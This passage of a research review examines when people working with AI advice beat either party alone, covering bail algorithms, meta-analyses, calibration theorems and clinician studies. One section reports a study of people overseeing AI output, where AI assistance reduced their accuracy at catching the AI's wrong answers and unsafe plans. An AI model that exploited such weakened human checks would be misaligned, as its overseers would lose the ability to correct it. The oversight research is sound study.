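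The algorithm alone would have set cash bail in about 36% of cases, and significantly more of its bail decisions than the judge's would have been unnecessary. Whether it does worse than the judge overall depends on how much an unnecessary bail decision counts relative to a signature bond that ends in a crime. For new crimes, the data favor the judge if the unnecessary bail decision counts at least 1.78 times as much. For violent crimes, which only 5% of people committed, the threshold is 0.35. Below these thresholds, the comparison is inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues summarize their results as showing that the algorithm performs worse than human decisions, which is too strong for new crimes if both errors count equally.

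Their analysis also evaluates each decision against one outcome at a time, although the recommendation is based on all three risks. When the outcome is new crime, for example, it counts bail as unnecessary for someone who would have missed a court date but committed no crime. This makes any stricter decision-maker look worse.

The researchers also gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, the facts the assessment uses and asked it to choose between a signature bond and bail. It too would have set unnecessary bail significantly more often than the judge. This test used only one older model and one set of instructions, and the judge could also consider information from the hearing.

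Ben-Michael and colleagues then used the trial data to learn two integration rules like those in the earlier sections, one for when to show the judge the recommendation and one for when the judge should follow it. Both apply only to people with a warning for violent crime and fairly high scores for the other two risks. For new crimes, showing the recommendation only in those cases would reduce the judge's error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it. The rule for following it would reduce errors by at least an estimated 0.4 points. This estimate is cautious because the method lets the algorithm overrule the judge only where the algorithm would do better even under the worst assumption about the missing outcomes.

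These small gains suggest that low compliance was not the main problem in Dane County, because the researchers found few cases in which the judge would have done better by following the recommendation. The results are interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method. But they are consistent with Dyevre's 2026 review, *Man and Machine*, which concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

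### The power to disregard an AI's output

The radiologists and judges in these studies could all overrule the AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output. It also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on such systems. The article cannot ensure that people overrule the right outputs, as the judges' results illustrate. The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, lists Article 14 among the duties that the European Commission proposed to postpone. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include some by courts, and in August 2028 for products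 covered by Annex I.

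## Whether people with AI advice beat the better of the two

The screening and court studies had no group in which the AI decided alone, so they could not directly test for synergy.

### Four results to compare

A fair test needs four results on the same kind of case. The example with 1,000 cases provides all four if the person follows 70% of the rule's recommendations.

| Who decides | Accuracy | What nobody can tell without this result |
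|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78% | Whether the AI helped |
| AI alone | 76% | Whether the person was needed |
| Person with the AI and the rule | 81.4% | What people do with the advice |
| The rule, applied automatically | 88% | Whether the rule or people's use of it limits the result |

On fake hotel reviews, the AI alone did better than people with its help, so leaving out the AI's own result would make the advice look like a success. A study also needs a result for the person alone, because a team that beats a weak AI might still do worse than the person would have done unaided.

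Studies of learning to defer often don't test people working with the AI. Results from clinicians who saw a deferral message show that this omission can make the studies' estimates too optimistic.

Researchers most often omit the automatic rule. If the visual puzzle experiment had omitted it, readers might have concluded that the AI's probabilities were useless. The IntegrAI user study omits it, so it cannot distinguish poor recommendations from people's failure to follow them.

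The rule must also come from different cases than those in the test, or it will look better than it is.

### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Since some experiments measure accuracy and others measure errors or quality, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

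The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the groups. *J* is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small experiments. If people with AI average 80%, the better party averages 83% and the standard deviation is 10 points, *g* is about −0.3. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the same gap would give about −0.6, so *g* doesn't measure the gap in percentage points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

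Their 2024 analysis covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis*, appeared in October 2026 and covers only generative AI, such as language models. The table gives each average with its 95% confidence interval.

| | 2024 analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
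| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370, from 106 experiments | 171, from 54 experiments |

Both analyses therefore found augmentation but negative synergy on average. They share almost no experiments, which makes the agreement more convincing. The newer estimate of synergy is lower, but this is weak evidence that human-AI combinations have become worse, because the intervals overlap and the estimate rises to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

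In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together beat both parties where people were better alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI where the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54). Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse on tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). It did better on tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. About 85% of the results came from choices between options, which are also the subject of IntegrAI.

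*AutoAnalysis* drew its augmentation figure from 1,955 results in 420 papers, but only about one experiment in eight also measured the AI alone. Researchers who include that comparison may study different tasks from those who do not. Smaller experiments also reported larger augmentation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

The comparison with the better party is slightly too strict, because luck partly determines which party looks better. If the two were equally good and each average came from 50 people's scores, this would lower *g* by about 0.08, which is too little to explain either result.

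AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting their data. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and so did an agent built on a different company's model. This agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about which papers to include, and it found no errors in the data from the 30 papers it checked. Finding no errors in a sample of 30 is still compatible with errors in up to about 10% of papers.

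About 94% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Neither analysis estimates the effect of recommendations about when to use an AI. Their averages mostly describe people who saw an AI's output and had to decide for themselves when to rely on it, which is the problem such recommendations are meant to solve.

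Synergy was higher in *AutoAnalysis* when people and AI divided the labor, for example by handling different parts of a task (*p* = 0.031). This fits the idea behind learning to defer, but it is a correlation, and researchers may divide the labor mainly in tasks that divide easily. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Synergy can also be higher than in other experiments without being above zero. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts of the task in advance, and they averaged 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

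### Combining two confidence scores

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that following whichever is more confident, the person or the AI, can do worse than either alone, even if both perfectly judge their own chances of being right.

One theorem assumes that the person and the AI each give a calibrated probability that the answer is "yes," and that a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into one answer, using no other information. A rule counts as reliable if it is never less accurate than the weaker party, whatever the cases. Under these assumptions, every reliable rule always follows the same party, except when the other party is completely certain.

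An invented set of 200 cases shows how the more confident party can mislead.

| Cases | Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Cases where "yes" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80% | 100 |
| 50 | 80% | 40% | 20 |
| 50 | 40% | 80% | 20 |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. The person puts the chance of "yes" at 80% in 150 cases, of which 120 are "yes," and at 40% in the other 50, of which 20 are "yes." The AI has the same totals. Each is right on 150 of the 200 cases, or 75%. The more confident answer is always "yes," so following it gives 140 right answers, or 70%. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

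Someone with a record of similar cases would notice that the answer is usually "no" when the two disagree. Answering "no" in those cases gives 160 right answers, or 80%, which is better than either party does alone. Learning to defer and IntegrAI both use such records, so the theorem does not rule out their success. But it does imply that good confidence scores alone cannot replace data on how people and the AI perform on the same cases, which is expensive to collect.

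The theorem shows that any rule of this kind that sometimes switches between the parties fails on some set of cases, but it doesn't show how common such cases are. A person who sees an AI's confidence score but has no record of its mistakes is in much the same position as the fixed rule, though they may also know something about the case that neither probability reflects.

The exception for certainty suggests a cautious arrangement in which one party normally decides and the other overrides only obvious errors. A probability of 95% would not be enough for a guarantee, because an answer with that probability may be right much less often when the parties disagree.

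### When both rely on the same evidence

People can also go wrong by treating an AI's agreement as independent confirmation, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study it in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*.

They give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who do not. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI reads the same scan in the same way and always flags the same patients as the doctor, its flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treated the AI's flag as independent would wrongly believe the patient was probably ill.

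Their general model concerns numerical estimates. Let *h* be the precision of the person's evidence, *a* that of the AI's and *p* that of what everyone knows beforehand, where higher precision means smaller errors. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The average squared errors are

- person alone: 1 / (*p* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1 / (*p* + *a*)
- person with AI: 1 / *T* + 2λ*a* / *T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*

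If *p*, *h* and *a* are all 1, the person and the AI each have an error of 0.50 alone. Together, their error is 0.33 with no overlap and 0.44 with an overlap of one half. The error is back to 0.50 at an overlap of three quarters and rises to 0.53 at an overlap of 0.9, where the person would do better without the AI.

Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, automation becomes unavoidable, because the AI alone will eventually beat the person with AI. That conclusion needs a further condition. By their formulas, the AI alone is better only when

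2λ*a* × (*p* + *a*) > *h* × (*p* + *h* + *a*)

Here λ*a* is the evidence the person and the AI share. If it is no more than half of *h*, the left side is always smaller, however good the AI becomes. So the AI must have access to more than half of the person's evidence before it can overtake them. A model that reads scans may never meet that condition if most of the doctor's evidence comes from examining the patient.

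In this model, someone who understood the overlap would never do worse with the AI, because correlation neglect is the only mistake that causes a loss. People also make other mistakes. When Noti and Chen's participants always saw an algorithm's estimate, they moved only about a third of the way toward it. This suggests that they gave the advice too little weight, whereas correlation neglect predicts that they would give it too much.

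### Which disagreements end well

If people always keep an answer on which they and the AI agree, only disagreements can produce synergy. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive two conditions for tasks with two possible answers:

- When people keep their own answer against the AI's, they are right more often than wrong.
- When people switch to the AI's answer, the AI is right more often than wrong.

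Together these conditions are necessary and sufficient for synergy. The proof works by counting decisions. Each time a person rightly rejects the AI's answer, the combination gains one correct decision over the AI alone, and each time they wrongly reject it, the combination loses one. The conditions therefore describe synergy after the fact rather than predict it, but they show which kind of disagreement is causing a loss.

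Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven sets of results in which clinicians answered, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final answer. Five of the sets used a simulated AI. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, show how people handled disagreements.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Right answers kept when the AI was wrong | Wrong answers changed when the AI was right |
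|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

Synergy appeared only in the last three, where clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. The 2024 meta-analysis showed the same pattern. Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap," in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its errors.

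Their own counts suggest instead that clinicians in the four failures lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice. In those failures, clinicians who had been right kept their answer against a wrong AI at least 85% of the time, more often than in two of the three successes. On the knee scans, they rightly overruled the AI 202 times and wrongly overruled it 238 times. Of the 284 cases in which they were wrong and the AI was right, they changed their answer in only 46.

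The remedy depends on the explanation. Campagner and colleagues suggest slowing people down, such as by having them answer before they see the AI's advice. Clinicians in all seven sets of results already did that, and it may have made them more attached to their first answer. Recommending which cases to use the AI on addresses this problem more directly, if people follow the recommendation.

### What a stronger AI changes

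Better models shrink the possible advantage of such a recommendation. Suppose a new version of the AI in the 1,000-case example is right on 88% of cases in region A, up from 70%, while the person is right on 90% and everything else stays the same.

| | Original AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78% | 78% |
| AI alone | 76% | 86.8% |
| Best rule | 88% | 88% |
| Gain over the better party | 10 points | 1.2 points |
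| Compliance needed to beat the better party | 55% | 89% |

The best rule and its accuracy are unchanged, but the person's advantage in region A is now only two points, so asking them gains little. If the person follows the recommendations at a rate *f* in both regions, accuracy is 76.8 + 11.2*f*, or 84.6% at 70% compliance. A study without an AI-only group would show the gain of 6.6 points over the person alone but not the loss of 2.2 points against the AI.

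Region A also becomes harder to find. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, it takes about 30 cases to estimate the original 20-point gap with a standard error half its size, and nearly 2,000 to do the same for the new two-point gap. The 400 images with real human answers in the traffic-light study would be far too few.

People could still add much more than 1.2 points if a system could identify the individual cases that they get right and the AI gets wrong. If errors are independent, there are about 101 such cases among the 1,000, and always choosing correctly between the person and the AI would raise accuracy to 96.9%. Two regions are too coarse to capture most of that gain. A stronger AI makes broad rules less useful and increases the value of signals that distinguish between similar cases.

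### Judging the work of AI systems

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for such signals in tasks where people check AI output, such as factual claims, possible lies and plans that might be unsafe. Their study is one of the few with all four results, and it covers 3,957 items from eight data sets, with judgments from 416 online workers. Three workers judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

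People working alone were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would therefore give an accuracy of 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. In general, choosing between two parties' answers can raise accuracy above the better party's by at most the smaller of those two shares.

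That figure is a generous upper limit, because someone who guesses on a yes-or-no item will be right half the time when the AI is wrong, and no system could learn which guesses will succeed. The researchers also chose tasks on which a test model scored below 70% and left out several on which models were already almost perfect, so the room for improvement may be much smaller on other tasks.

Automatic rules captured almost none of the possible gain from combining human and AI answers. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of data set, confidence signal and source of human answers. For each, they took the rule that did best on the test items, which favors the rules. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI. Some rules improved accuracy, but none did so consistently across tasks.

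The confidence signals were too weak. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. For agreement among the three people, the figure was 64%. Rescaling the scores made them better calibrated on average but did not help much in separating right answers from wrong ones.

Two kinds of assistance barely changed people's overall accuracy. In one, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini broke the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it had high confidence in. The table shows how people's answers changed.

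| | Without help | With Sonnet's candidate answers | Without help | With Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items the AI got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Help made people more accurate on items the AI got right, which hid their loss of accuracy on items it got wrong. That loss matters more for oversight, because a person adds nothing by approving the AI's correct answers unless they also catch its errors. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the candidate answers and to 84.9% with the smaller questions.

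One reason is that the second method often left people with little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions. When people chose from candidate answers, they rarely found the right one if Sonnet's first choice was wrong. On one set of possible lies, they picked it in only 11% of the responses where they chose a listed answer.

Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate rounds and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the workers may explain part of the change. On two data sets, the assistants also lacked the web search that the comparison models had. Still, the fall on items the AI got wrong appeared with both methods, and it fits the earlier experiments in which people followed an AI's wrong advice.

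### An AI that chooses when to involve a person

*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model had exact information about when its human partner had the advantage. The model and the person each controlled a figure in a small maze and had to get either figure to the exit in as few turns as possible. On each turn, the model moved its own figure, suggested a direction for the person to move in, or let the person choose.

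The researchers first measured how well four models solved mazes alone. Three completed at least 98% of them, and Command R, an older model from Cohere, completed 22%. Each model then played 120 games with people. The table shows how often each model gave the person the first move.

| Model | AI's route two steps shorter | Equal routes | Person's route two steps shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
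| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

How often an AI asks for help is a poor measure of how well it works with people. Command R gave the person the first move in more games than any other model, but its teams reached the exit least often. The three stronger models involved the person mostly when doing so helped, while Command R involved the person without any clear relation to the person's advantage.

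Li and colleagues studied only four models, so they cannot show that greater ability causes better choices about when to involve someone. Four of the paper's authors played all the human roles and may have known what to expect.

The choice was much easier in the maze than in most decisions because the model had the full map and could count the steps on each route. A model has no comparable way to work out whether a radiologist will read a particular scan correctly. On the first move, the models always told the person which way to go, so the person contributed a figure closer to the exit. The experiment therefore did not test whether a model can recognize when a person's judgment is better than its own.
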